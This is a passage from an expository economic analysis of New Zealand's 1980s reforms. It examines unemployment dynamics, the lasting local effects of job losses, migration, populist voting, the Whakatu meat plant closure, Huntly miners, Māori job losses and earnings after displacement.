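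The unemployment rate also does not distinguish part-time from full-time work. In Honey's census comparison, 27,297 more people were in work in 1996 than in 1986, but this net gain combined 114,777 more part-time workers with 87,480 fewer full-time workers. Men lost 100,236 full-time jobs, while women gained 12,756. Services added 133,000 jobs, more than the secondary sector lost, but women took 78% of that increase and men accounted for 77% of the secondary sector's losses. Growth in services could therefore restore total employment without re-employing many of the men who had worked in factories.

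The unemployment rate counts individuals, so it also doesn't show how work is shared between households. If two couples have two jobs between them, the rate is the same whether each couple has one job or one couple has both and the other has no wage. Callister (2001), whose research Stillman and colleagues summarise, found that job losses from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s led to rapid growth in the share of people living in households where nobody worked. He attributed this growth mainly to the labour market rather than to changes in how people lived, such as more adults living alone. His finding also suggests that many of the jobs women gained went to households that already had a wage, since otherwise they would have offset more of the men's losses.

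### Why one wave of job losses should fade

A simple model shows why unemployment that stays high for years needs an explanation beyond the first redundancies. Let u be the unemployment rate, s the share of employed people who lose their jobs each month, and f the share of unemployed people who find one. Leaving aside people who enter or leave the labour force, the monthly change in unemployment is the inflow minus the outflow:

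change in u = s × (1 − u) − f × u

Unemployment is steady when the two flows are equal, which happens at:

steady unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

If something pushes the rate away from this level and then stops, the gap closes at the rate s + f. After t months the remaining share of the gap is:

e^(−(s + f) × t)

Suppose that 1% of workers lose their jobs each month and 15% of unemployed people find one. Unemployment then settles at 1 ÷ 16, or 6.25%. If a single wave of redundancies raises it by six points, to 12.25%, half of the increase is gone in about four months and less than one point remains after a year. The increase fades quickly because many unemployed people find work even in a bad month, and in this model the newly redundant have the same chance as everyone else.

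Unemployment stays high only if there is a lasting change in the rate at which people lose jobs or the rate at which unemployed people find them. Steady unemployment rises to 11.8% if either job losses double to 2% a month or job finding halves to 7.5% a month. These cases can be told apart using a survey that follows the same people over time, but not from the unemployment rate alone.

### What happened to the two rates

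The Household Labour Force Survey keeps each home in its sample for two years, so researchers can compare a person's employment status from one quarter to the next. Irvine found that about 44% of people unemployed in one quarter of 1986 had a job in the following quarter. That share fell to about 31% by the end of 1988 and to 24% in 1991 and 1992. In mid-1994, unemployment was well below its peak, but the share had recovered only to 28%.

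Even the lowest of these rates, a 24% chance per quarter, is too high for a single wave of redundancies in 1987 to explain unemployment in 1992. It is equivalent to about 9% a month, and Silverstone and Bell's data imply that somewhat under 1% of workers a month were moving directly from jobs into unemployment. At those rates, half of a one-off rise in unemployment would disappear in seven months and nine-tenths in two years. Some people had much poorer chances than average. Irvine found that unemployed people who had not worked for over two years had a 13% chance of being in work the next quarter, but half of a group with even those odds would find work within about 15 months.

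Silverstone and Gorbey conclude that unemployment rose until 1991 because more people were entering it and a smaller share were leaving. The formula gives a rough estimate of how much each contributed. For steady unemployment to rise from 4% to 10.3%, the ratio of the job-loss rate (s) to the job-finding rate (f) has to rise by a factor of about 2.8. The fall in job finding from 44% to 24% accounts for a factor of 1.8, and a rise of about half in the job-loss rate would account for the rest. On a logarithmic scale, the fall in job finding explains about 60% of the change.

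*Unemployment Dynamics in the OECD* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2011) gives job finding a larger role, estimating that changes in the rate at which people left unemployment explain 88% of the variation in New Zealand's unemployment between 1986 and 2009. However, the paper counts people who stopped looking for work as leaving unemployment, covers a period extending far beyond the reforms, and notes that annual data understate the effect of people becoming unemployed. The two estimates measure slightly different things, but both attribute the larger share of the variation to the difficulty of getting out of unemployment.

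The simple formula is particularly weak for New Zealand, where many people moved in and out of the labour force. Silverstone and Bell found that it tracks changes in unemployment closely but gives an average of 4.4% for 1991–2011, compared with an actual 6.3%. In their matched sample, between late 1990 and mid-1991, slightly more people moved from unemployment into jobs each quarter (26,200) than from jobs into unemployment (25,200). Unemployment still rose because 32,300 people from outside the labour force began looking for work each quarter, while only 25,100 unemployed people stopped looking. The newcomers would have included school leavers and some people who had lost a job earlier but hadn't immediately looked for another.

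These flows are less reliable than the unemployment rate. The matched sample leaves out people who moved house between interviews, some of whom moved to take a job. One member of a household may also answer for the others and get their status wrong. In data for 2003–09, Silverstone and Bell found that 12–15% of recorded moves from work to unemployment contradicted the person's other answers. Errors of that size could distort the level of the flows, but only a very large increase in errors could make job finding appear to fall by nearly half.

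### Why job finding fell

One possible reason is that employers did not hire more people when more people were looking for work. Irvine's totals allow a rough test. The number of unemployed people in his matched sample doubled, from an average of 54,400 in 1986–90 to 107,900 in 1990–93. If each unemployed person's chance of finding a job had stayed the same, the number finding work each quarter would also have doubled, from 19,400 to about 38,500. It rose to 27,400. The number of people who moved into jobs from outside the labour force each quarter fell from 53,000 to 47,900. Employers therefore hired about 72,400 people a quarter from these two groups in the first period and 75,300 in the second, an increase of 4%.

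That is close to a fixed number of openings for many more job seekers, which fits the argument that when many people lose their jobs at once, each waits longer for a new one. But it does not show that the speed of reform limited hiring. High interest rates and the 1987 share-market crash could have had the same effect, and the totals leave out people who went straight from one job to another.

Another possibility is mismatch, where vacancies exist but the unemployed live elsewhere or lack the right skills. A common index of regional mismatch is:

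½ × the sum over regions of |share of unemployed − share of vacancies|

Harris, Chapple and Silverstone (1996), in *Unemployment*, calculated indices of the mismatch between unemployed people and vacancies, by region and by occupation, for short periods in the 1980s. If one of two regions has 60% of the unemployed but 40% of the vacancies, the regional index is 0.2, meaning that a fifth of all unemployed people would have to move for the shares to match. According to Stillman and colleagues, Harris et al. found significant mismatch between regions after the reforms. The gap between the highest and lowest regional unemployment rates was still widening after national unemployment peaked, and reached 6.9 percentage points in 1994.

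Irvine's data offer indirect evidence on skills mismatch. Between 1986–90 and 1990–94, the chance that an unemployed person without qualifications would be in work the next quarter fell from 31% to 19%, a drop of almost two-fifths. For people with both school and later qualifications, it fell from 49% to 36%, a drop of about a quarter. The larger drop for unqualified people may mean that employers needed different skills, or that they became choosier when they had more applicants. Mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the best-qualified group also found work much less often than before.

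Long unemployment may itself have made people harder to employ. In 1990–94, unemployed people who had worked within the past six months had a 38% chance of being in a job the next quarter, compared with 20% for those who had last worked one to two years earlier. Part of that gap exists because the people employers most want to hire find work first, so those still unemployed are increasingly people who would have struggled from the start. Elsby and colleagues found that the chance of leaving unemployment in New Zealand varied with how long people had been unemployed, but their test cannot separate this sorting from a loss of skills or confidence.

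But the growing share of long-term unemployed people cannot explain all of the fall in job finding. In the early 1990s, people with recent work experience had a 38% chance of finding a job. That was lower than the 44% average for all unemployed people in 1986, before the reforms took hold, even though that average included people who had been out of work for years.

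## Whether towns and regions recovered

The places that lost the most employment between 1986 and 1991 were still well behind in 2001, although work had become easier to find nationally. The best evidence comes from Stillman and colleagues, who used census records of every resident aged 25 to 54 to follow 140 areas from 1986 to 2001. Studies of larger regions reach a more hopeful conclusion, that people soon moved to where the jobs were.

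### A comparison of 140 areas

The 140 areas are local labour market areas, districts where most residents also work and most workers also live. Stillman and colleagues drew the boundaries from 1991 commuting data and kept them fixed for all four censuses from 1986 to 2001. Each area had at least about 2,000 workers. Some areas covered a city and its surroundings, and others covered a small service town and the countryside around it.

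An area's employment shock is the change in its employment rate between the 1986 and 1991 censuses. The rate fell by 5 percentage points in the average area and by about 10 points or more in the worst-hit tenth. It did not fall in the least-affected tenth, and it rose in only 14 areas. Areas with high employment in 1986 tended to have smaller falls, so existing gaps between areas widened.

Averages weighted by population show a partial recovery. The employment rate for this age group was 78% in 1986, 72% in 1991, 74% in 1996 and 76% in 2001, so two-thirds of the loss had gone after ten years. But the standard deviation between areas, a measure of how far a typical area is from the average, doubled from 2 points to 4 between 1986 and 1991, and was still 4 in 2001. That would happen if all areas improved by similar amounts and the worst-hit never caught up. It could also happen if different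 areas fell behind later on, so Stillman and colleagues used a regression to check whether the same areas stayed behind:

employment rate in 2001 = constant + γ × employment shock + effects of other changes in 1986–91 + effects of conditions in 1986 + unexplained remainder

Gamma (γ) measures persistence, or how much of a shock remains after a given time. If an area had lost one point more than a similar area by 1991, a γ of 1 means it was still a full point behind in 2001, and a γ of 0 means it had caught up. The conditions in 1986 include employment, income, population and house prices, along with residents' age, sex, ethnicity, birthplace and qualifications. The other changes are in population and house prices between 1986 and 1991.

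### Two towns

The estimate of γ is 0.85 for 1996 and 0.75 for 2001. Suppose two towns were alike in 1986, both with the national employment rate of 78%. Town A's rate then follows the national average, while Town B's falls 10 percentage points further, roughly the gap between the worst-hit and best-off tenths of areas.

| Census | Town A (%) | Town B (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 78 | 78 | 0 |
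| 1991 | 72 | 62 | 10 |
| 1996 | 74 | 65.5 | 8.5 |
| 2001 | 76 | 68.5 | 7.5 |

Town B's employment rate rises by 6.5 points in ten years, mostly because of the national recovery, but it is still 9.5 points below its level before the job losses. The town has made up only a quarter of the amount by which its fall in employment exceeded the national fall.

If the gap kept closing at the same rate, about 2.9% a year, half of it would remain after about 24 years, in 2015. This extrapolation is uncertain because the margin of error around the 2001 estimate of γ runs from about 0.5 to 1, so the half-life could be ten years, or the gap might not have been closing at all. The estimate also depends on what the regression controls for. When Stillman and colleagues added each area's mix of industries and occupations, γ for 2001 rose to 0.82, which implies a half-life of about 35 years. The rate may also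 have changed, since the strong labour market of the early 2000s may have helped the weakest towns more than conditions in the 1990s did.

The regression also gives little sign that towns were being pulled back towards their old positions. An area's 1991 employment rate is its 1986 rate plus the shock, so the equation for 2001 can be rearranged, using the unrounded estimates, as:

employment rate in 2001 = 0.75 × rate in 1991 − 0.07 × rate in 1986 + the other terms

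Once an area's 1991 rate is known, its 1986 rate adds almost nothing to a prediction of its rebound. If towns that did well before the reforms had a lasting advantage, such as a good location, their 1986 rates should help predict a stronger rebound. But areas differed little in 1986, so the data can't rule out a modest effect of this kind.

### Incomes, skills and population

Town B's average income fell further behind Town A's over time. By the main estimates, it would have been about 11% lower in 1996 and 13% lower in 2001. Stillman and colleagues see this as a sign that wages adjusted to the loss of jobs, but the census recorded total income, not wages, and the average includes people without work. Town B would have had about 10% fewer earners per resident than Town A in 2001, which could by itself explain most of the income gap.

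The income result is also weaker than the employment result. With industries and occupations held constant, the effect for 1996 shrinks by almost two-thirds and could be due to chance, though the 2001 effect remains. The abstract of the 2008 working paper lists higher incomes among the long-term advantages of areas with smaller shocks. The abstract of the version Stillman and colleagues published in the Journal of Comparative Economics in 2010 keeps the findings on employment and skills but omits incomes.

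The study measured skills by giving each qualification, industry and occupation a fixed value, the average income of people in that group across the country in 1986, so an area's index changes only when its mix of people or jobs changes. An area that had lost 10 points more employment scored about 9% lower for its industries in 1996 and 5.5% lower in 2001. The gap for occupations narrowed from about 8% to 4%, but the gap for residents' qualifications narrowed only from 3.6% to 3.3%. People in work showed no clear difference in qualifications, so the shortfall was mostly among residents without jobs. This fits the national survey, in which unqualified people had poor chances of finding work.

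Stillman and colleagues write that employment shocks had no relationship with later population, and their main estimates support this. But when they hold industries and occupations constant, their estimates imply that Town B would have had about 5% fewer people than Town A in 1996 and 12% fewer in 2001, and neither gap is likely to be due to chance. The regressions also hold constant the population change between 1986 and 1991, so they don't count departures in those first five years as part of the effect. At most, the main result means that the employment shock did not cause hard-hit areas to keep losing people after 1991.

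The early departures had lasting effects of their own. An area whose population grew by 1% more between 1986 and 1991 was 1.3% larger in 1996 and 1.5% larger in 2001, so places that shrank early continued to fall behind. House prices also diverged, falling by at least 24% in the worst-hit tenth of areas and rising by at least 27% in the top tenth, and the differences were still visible in 2001. Homeowners who wanted to leave a declining town for work would have had to sell at a low price and buy somewhere more expensive. Some redundancy packages tried to solve this problem by buying workers' houses.

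### Areas with larger Māori populations

Places with a higher share of Māori residents did worse than other places that had looked similar in 1986. Where the Māori share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, the employment rate was 2.4 points lower in 1991, 3.3 points lower in 1996 and 3.1 points lower in 2001. Average incomes were also lower, by 1.4% in 1991 and 2.4% in 2001.

The regression holds employment and income in 1986 constant, so these gaps are in addition to any that existed then. Stillman and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with reforms that hit lower-skilled communities especially hard. But skills cannot fully explain it, because the regression also controls for residents' qualifications. Controlling for industries and occupations as well slightly widens the 2001 employment gap, to 3.6 points. Among areas with similar qualifications and jobs in 1986,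 those with more Māori residents still tended to lose more employment.

This result could come from discrimination in hiring, weaker contacts with employers who were still recruiting, or ties to family and land that made moving hard, and the census data cannot separate these causes. The regression also compares areas rather than people, so it would look the same if the jobs had been lost by Māori residents or by their neighbours. Māori unemployment of 25% in the early 1990s makes it likely that Māori residents bore much of the extra loss.

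### How much of the damage came from reform

The employment shock includes all changes in an area's employment between 1986 and 1991, whether they came from the reforms, the recession or purely local events such as the failure of a badly run firm. It leaves out changes before the 1986 census because Stillman and colleagues had no access to the 1981 records, but most of the harm came after that census.

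A later study helps to rule out local accidents as the main cause. Levi, Sin and Stillman (2023), in *The lasting impact of external shocks on political opinions and populist voting*, predicted how much income each area would lose between 1986 and 1991 from the jobs its residents had held beforehand:

predicted loss = the sum over industries of (industry's share of the area in 1986 × national income loss among people in that industry)

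The prediction covers 265 industries and treats people without work as one more. It uses no information about what happened locally after 1986, yet it tracks the actual losses well. For each extra point of predicted loss, an area lost about two points of income, possibly because the first job cuts also reduced trade for local shops and suppliers. Five industries account for almost a third of the weight in the prediction. Three of them are rail transport, water transport and rail equipment manufacturing, and the government had restructured its railway and shipping businesses in these years. A fourth is crop farming, which had lost its subsidies.

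How an area fared therefore depended heavily on what it had produced in 1986, as one would expect if the reforms caused much of the damage. But high interest rates and an expensive dollar also hurt some industries more than others, and this method doesn't separate export factories that closed because of the exchange rate from those that closed because they had lost their protection. The persistence estimates don't separate these causes either. They show how long local losses lasted, but because they compare larger losses with smaller ones, they don't show whether areas would have recovered better if the same losses had been spread over more years.

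### Whether people moved to the jobs

A town's employment rate can recover without any new jobs if enough people leave. Take a town of 1,000 people aged 25 to 54, of whom 780 work. If 100 jobs disappear, the rate falls from 78% to 68%. If 128 people then move away and the remaining 680 jobs stay filled, it returns to 78%. The number of people who leave has to exceed the number of jobs lost because some people, such as parents at home, were not working before the job losses.

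The employment rate therefore misses some of the harm. Stillman and colleagues observed that in the South Island the shocks mainly affected population and house prices, while employment rates changed little. A town that lost people quickly could look unharmed on their main measure. The rate also doesn't show what happened to the people who left. They may have found good jobs in Auckland or ended up looking for work there, and only records that follow individual workers can show which.

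*Modelling Regional Labour Market Adjustment in New Zealand* (Choy, Maré and Mawson, 2002) found that moving away was by far the most important response to local job losses. The study used quarterly survey data from 1985 to 2001 for 12 regions. Its model predicts each region's employment, unemployment and participation, relative to the nation, from the previous four quarters. The model was then used to estimate what follows an unexpected fall in employment. Migration was inferred from the other figures, not observed directly. For example, if a region has 1% fewer jobs and its employment rate is only 0.3% lower, its working-age population must be about 0.7% smaller.

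For a region that loses 100 jobs, the main version of the model gives these results, in which rounding makes some columns fall short of their totals:

| | Same quarter | After 1 year | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs still missing | 100 | 58 | 43 |
| Matched by people moving away | 71 | 47 | 42 |
| Matched by people leaving the labour force | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Matched by higher unemployment | 6 | 2 | 0 |

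In the first quarter, 104 people leave, including family members and others who had not been working. Wages hardly change, and after six years the region has fewer people, but those who remain are as likely to have a job as before.

Grimes, Maré and Morten (2007), in *Adjustment in Local Labour and Housing Markets*, found much the same result when they traced the effect of job gains in 15 regions between 1989 and 2006. When a region gained 100 jobs, newcomers filled 75 of them at once. Six years later, 48 of the extra jobs remained, and newcomers filled all of them. Nationally, migration accounted for only about half of the extra jobs, and people already in New Zealand filled the rest.

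In Town B, by contrast, three-quarters of the extra fall in the employment rate remained after ten years. The size of the areas does not easily explain the difference. The 12 regions averaged 320,000 people, more than ten times as many as the average labour market area. Choy and colleagues point out that people in smaller places have fewer alternatives nearby and are more likely to have to leave, so migration should have been stronger in the 140 areas. They also report that Chapple (2000), using censuses from 1981 to 1996 and even smaller urban areas, found a much weaker migration response than they did. The results therefore divide between census studies of small areas and survey-based models of large regions.

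One reason for the disagreement is that averages for large regions can obscure struggling towns. If a mining town stays depressed while a city an hour away in the same region grows, the region's employment rate may still return to normal.

The regional models also build in much of the recovery they report. Both assume that a region's employment and participation rates, relative to the nation, eventually return to a normal level. Grimes and colleagues say that this return is "a consequence of their stationarity", the technical term for the assumption. Statistical tests gave the assumption reasonable support, but the models estimate each region's normal level from the same data. Most of the years in Choy and colleagues' data came after the big job losses, and Grimes and colleagues' data start in 1989. A region whose employment rate fell permanently in 1988 would therefore have a low normal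 level in these models, and would appear to have recovered as soon as it settled there.

The estimated number of jobs in the long run depends on another modelling choice. When Choy and colleagues assumed that a region's share of national employment also returns to normal, only 3 of the 100 jobs were still missing after six years, compared with 43 in the main version. They acknowledge that their method suits the first few years and cannot settle the long-run effect.

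Even the short-run result is suspiciously fast, since few families could sell a house and move within three months. Survey errors may be part of the reason. If the sample includes too few households from a region in one quarter, its counts of workers and residents will both fall, and in the model this looks the same as people losing jobs and leaving. Grimes and colleagues warn that a change in how the survey rotated its sample may have caused sudden jumps in the recorded population of some regions. A census has much less of this problem because it tries to count everyone, but it doesn't show what happens in the five years between counts.

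Both regional studies describe a shock to one region while the others are unaffected, so people can gain by moving. But in the late 1980s the employment rate fell in 126 of the 140 areas. Choy and colleagues found that nationwide shocks lasted longer than regional ones, and they suggest that people have little to gain by moving when conditions are poor everywhere. Their figures for a typical regional shock therefore probably overstate how much migration helped towns in the years when most of the jobs disappeared.

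Neither regional study shows who left. Choy and colleagues cite earlier New Zealand research which found that less skilled people moved relatively little and depended more on how their own region fared. If the workers with the best prospects left first, many people could have moved while employment stayed low in the towns they left. The small-area census regressions deserve more weight on whether places recovered, because they follow actual towns through the shock. They were not designed to measure migration, though, and the regional models are better evidence that many people responded by moving.

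### Effects on voting

Areas with larger losses were also more likely to turn against the two parties that had carried out the reforms. Winston Peters, a former National politician, founded New Zealand First in 1993 as a nationalist party that opposed the sale of state assets and wanted less immigration. It won 13.5% of the party vote in 1996 and entered government with National.

Levi and colleagues matched 3,472 people in that year's election survey to the areas where they lived. They predicted each area's income losses from its 1986 industries, and estimate that one extra percentage point of lost income raised the New Zealand First vote by 1.2 points. Predicted support rises from 6.9% in the quarter of areas with the smallest losses to 18.2% in the quarter with the largest. Other ways of using the same industry data give an effect of about 0.5 points, which is still large for a party that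 11% of eligible voters supported.

The effect on voting extended beyond people who had done badly themselves. It was similar across levels of education and income, though stronger among older people and those without work. It appeared only in thinly populated areas and those with few immigrants before 1986. People in harder-hit areas were more likely to distrust both main parties, want a strong leader and favour redistribution. These and other differences in opinion explain about a third of the effect. Levi and colleagues found no clear change in turnout or in support for other parties.

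Many people had moved by 1996, which complicates the comparison. About 71% of those surveyed had lived in the same community for ten years, and the results are similar for them alone. But the estimates from predicted losses are larger than those from actual losses. Levi and colleagues think this is probably because some of the people whom the reforms hurt most, and who were most likely to vote for the party, had left the hardest-hit areas.

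It is less clear how long the political effect lasted. The abstract of the working paper, *Understanding the Origins of Populist Political Parties* (Levi, Sin and Stillman, 2021), reports effects on voting "even twenty years later", but the tables in the published article support a shorter period. For elections from 1999 to 2008, each extra point of income loss raised New Zealand First's vote by about 0.26 points, an estimate only just distinguishable from chance. The estimate for 2011 to 2020 is 0.01, effectively zero. Levi and colleagues suspect that the main parties had by then moved closer to New Zealand First's positions. If so, the party could have lost its extra votes even if the resentment behind them remained.

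## What happened to the workers who lost their jobs

The best evidence from the time on what happened to individual workers is one careful health study, along with interviews in two places that lost a large employer. Figures for whole towns do not show what happened to individuals, and no national record traced the earnings of people who lost their jobs in the 1980s. Studies of job losses after 2000 are the closest substitute for those earnings records.

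### Two meat plants in Hawke's Bay

About 2,000 people lost their jobs on 10 October 1986, when the Whakatu meat-processing plant closed in Hawke's Bay, on the east coast of the North Island. Keefe-Ormsby, in *Tihei Mauri Ora*, traces the closure to an industry plan. Farm subsidies had increased the supply of livestock, and companies had opened more plants. After the government deregulated the industry in 1981 and then cut the subsidies, the companies decided that the lower North Island had 9 to 14 more slaughter lines than it needed. They found it cheaper to close one large plant than to close lines at several, and agreed to share the cost.

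Tomoana, a similar plant nearby, stayed open until August 1994, so health researchers at the University of Otago, led by Keefe-Ormsby, could compare 1,945 people who had lost their jobs at Whakatu with 1,767 who worked at Tomoana. They used national records of deaths, cancer diagnoses and public hospital admissions over eight years, and follow-up was 96% complete for both plants.

Ill people are more likely to lose a job and less likely to find another, so simply comparing unemployed and employed people exaggerates the harm that unemployment does. This design avoids that problem because everyone at Whakatu lost their job, whether healthy or not. Tomoana's workers are also a fairer comparison than the general population, because New Zealand meat workers have had higher death rates than other people.

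After allowing for age, sex and ethnicity, the researchers found that the Whakatu workers were 2.47 times as likely to harm themselves so seriously that they died or went to hospital. The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably consistent with the data, was 1.04 to 5.89, so the true increase could have been very small or nearly sixfold. The risk of hospital admission for mental illness was 1.17 times as high, but the interval of 0.68 to 2.01 is consistent with no difference. The researchers found no clear difference in deaths, cancer or other serious illness.

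The self-harm result could be due to chance, because testing several outcomes makes it more likely that one will show an apparent effect. But the redundant group included people who were back at work within weeks. If the harm fell mainly on those who stayed out of work, the group average understates the effect on them.

A longer follow-up found that after 11 years, the Whakatu workers had a significantly higher risk of dying than the Tomoana group, both overall and from cancer, although they had no more cancer diagnoses. Smoking probably doesn't explain the extra cancer deaths, since the relative risk was lower for smoking-related cancers than for others. More deaths without more diagnoses could mean that former Whakatu workers got treatment later, and several people in the interviews said that former workmates avoided doctors and dentists because of the cost. By then, about 36% of the Tomoana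 group had also lost their jobs when that plant closed, which Keefe-Ormsby expects made the difference between the groups look smaller than it should.

Other research links job loss to poor health. *Involuntary job loss* (2021), a working paper from the New Zealand research institute Motu, concludes that losing a job involuntarily harms mental health in the short term and affects the risk of death in the long term. *Health and mass unemployment events*, a review of research on large layoffs, cites a British study in which people who remained out of work saw their doctors 57% more often than those who had found new jobs, and went to hospital twice as often. Employers are less likely to hire people who are ill, which must explain some of that difference, so the Hawke's Bay comparison is better evidence that job loss itself does harm.

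### Whakatu ten years later

In 1996 the Otago team interviewed 34 Māori who had worked at Whakatu or had close ties to it. Work there had paid very well. In the busy season, butchers on the slaughter line took home between $600 and $1,200 a week, when average weekly earnings were $412 before tax. One participant said that on the day of the closure, the general manager had assured staff that the plant's future was secure. Many workers learned of the closure from the television news.

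Some found jobs at other meat plants within weeks, but these generally paid less, and a few were so far away that men lived apart from their families. Others drove trucks, pruned fruit trees, became teachers, started businesses or left for Australia. One man had worked in several jobs since and enjoyed the change. He thought he would probably still be at Whakatu if it had stayed open. Another former worker knew people earning a third of their old pay or less.

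Participants agreed that older men had the most trouble. One man said of those in their fifties, "They were getting up all right but had nowhere to go." The employment office told some of them they were too old to work. Women generally adjusted sooner. Several participants thought this was because women had taken the job to help buy a house or support their families, while many of the men had built their lives around the plant.

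Whakatu hired through families, so a household could lose two or more wages on the same day. After the closure, one woman advised her daughters not to work where their husbands did. When Tomoana closed eight years later, the husbands lost their jobs but the daughters kept theirs. Money problems also strained marriages. Women in one discussion group described couples who separated so that each parent could claim a sole parent's benefit, and said some of these separations became real.

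These accounts show how a closure affected people's lives, but not how many workers recovered. The team found participants through family ties and old workmates, a method that tends to miss people who had moved away or lost touch. All eight men in the men's discussion group had at least some paid work. Memory is also unreliable for numbers. Several participants said many older men had died since the closure, but the hospital and death records showed no clear rise in deaths over the first eight years.

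### The Huntly miners

Dillon used similar methods with the Huntly miners, who had some reason to think their jobs were safe before the cuts of 1987. In 1986, the Ministry of Energy had reached an agreement with the state's coal and electricity businesses that would have guaranteed more than 800 jobs at Huntly, but the move to separate corporations put the agreement in doubt. *Huntly workers strike* reported that the workers responded to the cuts with a 24-hour strike three weeks before the new coal company took over.

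Dillon found that redundancy led to new opportunities for some miners and ended the working lives of others. The state mines had hired several generations of the same families, and people in the town believed the mines had an unwritten duty to provide work. The State-Owned Enterprises Act replaced this understanding with a general clause on social responsibility, which did not prevent the cuts.

Illiteracy and domestic violence became apparent in Huntly at the time. The illiteracy must have existed before the redundancies, which probably exposed it because men who had got their jobs through relatives now had to apply to strangers. Some of the violence may also have existed earlier and only then come to light, and interviews alone cannot establish how much of it was new. The interviews also have no comparison group. Some of the older miners would have stopped work within a few years anyway,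 and only records of similar miners who kept their jobs could show how many retired early because of the cuts.

### Why Māori workers lost so many jobs

About 40% of the Whakatu workforce was Māori, several times the Māori share of New Zealand's workers. Keefe-Ormsby writes that before the reforms, Māori were more likely than other New Zealanders to be in the labour force, but they worked mostly in unskilled and semi-skilled jobs. Many of these jobs were in meat processing, manufacturing, forestry and the railways, which all made deep cuts within a few years. According to Keefe-Ormsby, more than 40,000 Māori became redundant in the 1980s and 1990s.

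This concentration had a history going back to the nineteenth century, when settlers in Hawke's Bay acquired Māori land through leases, debts and sales that many of the owners disputed. Settlers' descendants and other farmers later owned the Whakatu plant as a cooperative, while Māori from the surrounding communities worked there for wages. When the plant closed, few of the Māori workers' families had farms or businesses to fall back on.

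Family hiring made the losses worse. People found work at Whakatu through parents, cousins and friends, and in some families four generations had worked there. After the closure, many of the relatives who might have recommended someone for a job were looking for work themselves.

Māori workers also had more trouble finding new jobs. The reasons given in a 1998 government analysis, cited by Keefe-Ormsby, include a young population, fewer qualifications and low numbers in growing industries. Discrimination may have contributed too, since skills and industries did not fully explain why places with more Māori residents lost more employment.

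The heavy Māori job losses of the 1980s probably had more to do with which industries were cutting jobs than with employers choosing Māori workers for redundancy. *The longer term impacts of job displacement on labour market outcomes* (Hyslop and Townsend, 2017) examined people who lost jobs later, between 2001 and 2010, when cuts were less concentrated. Māori made up 12% of the displaced workers and 11% of workers who were not displaced. Māori and European workers who were similar in traits such as age, qualifications, industry and occupation had almost the same chance of losing a job. But the study excluded people who had been in a job for less than a year, and displaced workers in that group were more likely to be Māori.

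Some Māori communities gained something from the upheaval. Former Whakatu workers on the dole helped build and renovate marae, the meeting grounds at the centre of Māori community life, and more people took classes in Māori language and culture. Keefe-Ormsby notes that standing in Māori society traditionally depended more on descent and reputation than on occupation. This may have protected some people's self-worth, though it did not replace their wages.

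### Earnings after later job losses

The monthly tax records researchers use to follow New Zealanders' earnings begin in April 1999. Hyslop and Townsend linked them to a household survey that asked people why they had left a job. Their sample contained 1,245 people aged 20 to 64 who had been laid off, dismissed or made redundant from a job they had held for at least a year. They set the one-year minimum to exclude most dismissals for misconduct.

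To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they built a matched comparison group. They first calculated each worker's probability of displacement:

probability = e^(score) ÷ (1 + e^(score))

The score is a weighted sum of traits such as age, sex, ethnicity, qualifications, industry, occupation, time in the job, and past employment and pay. They then matched each displaced worker with up to ten others whose probabilities were within one percentage point, and calculated:

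effect of job loss = average of (displaced worker's outcome − average outcome of that worker's matches)

The table shows the results. Hyslop and Townsend report pay and income gaps in logarithms, which convert to percentages as 1 − e^(−gap), so a gap of 0.314 becomes 27%.

| Year after job loss | Share in waged work (points) | Monthly pay of those in work | Share on a main benefit (points) | Income of those with wages or a benefit |
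|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −24 | −27% | +10 | −31% |
| 2 | −13 | −22% | +7 | −25% |
| 3 | −9 | −20% | +6 | −20% |
| 4 | −8 | −14% | +5 | −17% |
| 5 | −8 | −13% | +4 | −17% |

Most of the recovery in employment came in the first two or three years, but even people who found work again still earned less after five years. The income gap is larger than the pay gap because it includes people who lived only on a benefit.

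Displaced workers earned about 48% less than the matched workers in the first year and 21% less in the fifth, according to a rough calculation that combines the losses from joblessness and lower pay. The calculation assumes that 85% of the matched workers had jobs each year, which is close to the actual rate in the second year. Over five years, the displaced workers lost about one and a half years' earnings, before counting benefits or redundancy pay.

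Two other New Zealand studies reached similar results. Dixon and Stillman's *The impact of firm closure on worker's future labour market outcomes* (2009) used tax records to study plants that closed between 2001 and 2004. According to Hyslop and Townsend's summary, workers' employment rates were 17% lower and their monthly earnings 22% lower after one year, and 12% and 16% lower after four. Dixon and Maré (2013), whose work Hyslop and Townsend extend, used the household survey alone. They found employment 27% lower in the first year, 14% in the second and 8% in the third. Among people who had found new jobs, hourly wages were 12%, 11% and 7% lower, so shorter hours cannot explain all of the fall in pay.

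Workers who lose their jobs may earn less in their next ones because their skills were useful mainly to their old employer, because a good match takes time to find again, or because the old job paid more than others that needed the same skills. The last reason fits Whakatu, where a strong union had won high wages. A butcher there who became a fruit picker could lose most of his pay even if he was out of work for only a few weeks.

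Age made the largest difference:

| Age at job loss | Employment, year 1 (points) | Employment, year 5 (points) | Pay, year 1 | Pay, year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | −18 | −3 | −20% | −3% |
| 30–49 | −23 | −7 | −24% | −14% |
| 50–64 | −32 | −11 | −36% | −23% |

The fifth-year gaps for people under 30 could be due to chance. Hyslop and Townsend (2019) also conclude in the journal version of the study, *The Longer‐term Impacts of Job Displacement on Labour Market Outcomes*, that the harm was concentrated among older workers. This matches what people at Whakatu had said about men in their fifties. Women's employment fell slightly more than men's and their pay fell slightly less, but these differences were too small to be certain.

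The estimates have weaknesses that mostly exaggerate the harm. The comparison group contained only people who never reported losing a job during the survey, so it was luckier than the workforce as a whole. The tax records also leave out income from self-employment and don't show who moved abroad, so a redundant worker who started a business or took a job in Australia looks the same as one with no work. The long-term employment gap also depends on the method used. After five years it is 8 points in the table, but about 12 in a regression on the same data.

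### Why the losses of 1987–92 were probably larger

Most of the people in these studies lost their jobs in a much better labour market than workers faced during the reforms. In the early 2000s, national unemployment was around half its 1991–92 peak or lower. About 2% of workers were displaced in a typical year after 2000, and they were spread across many employers and districts. During the reforms, by contrast, hundreds of miners began looking for work in the small town of Huntly in the same month.

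Hyslop and Townsend's displaced workers also differed from those at Whakatu and Huntly. Only a fifth had no qualifications, and on average they had spent less than six years in the job. Many people at Whakatu and Huntly had spent most of their working lives with one employer and had learned their skills there. British research that Hyslop and Townsend cite found larger losses among older workers and those who had been in their jobs longer.

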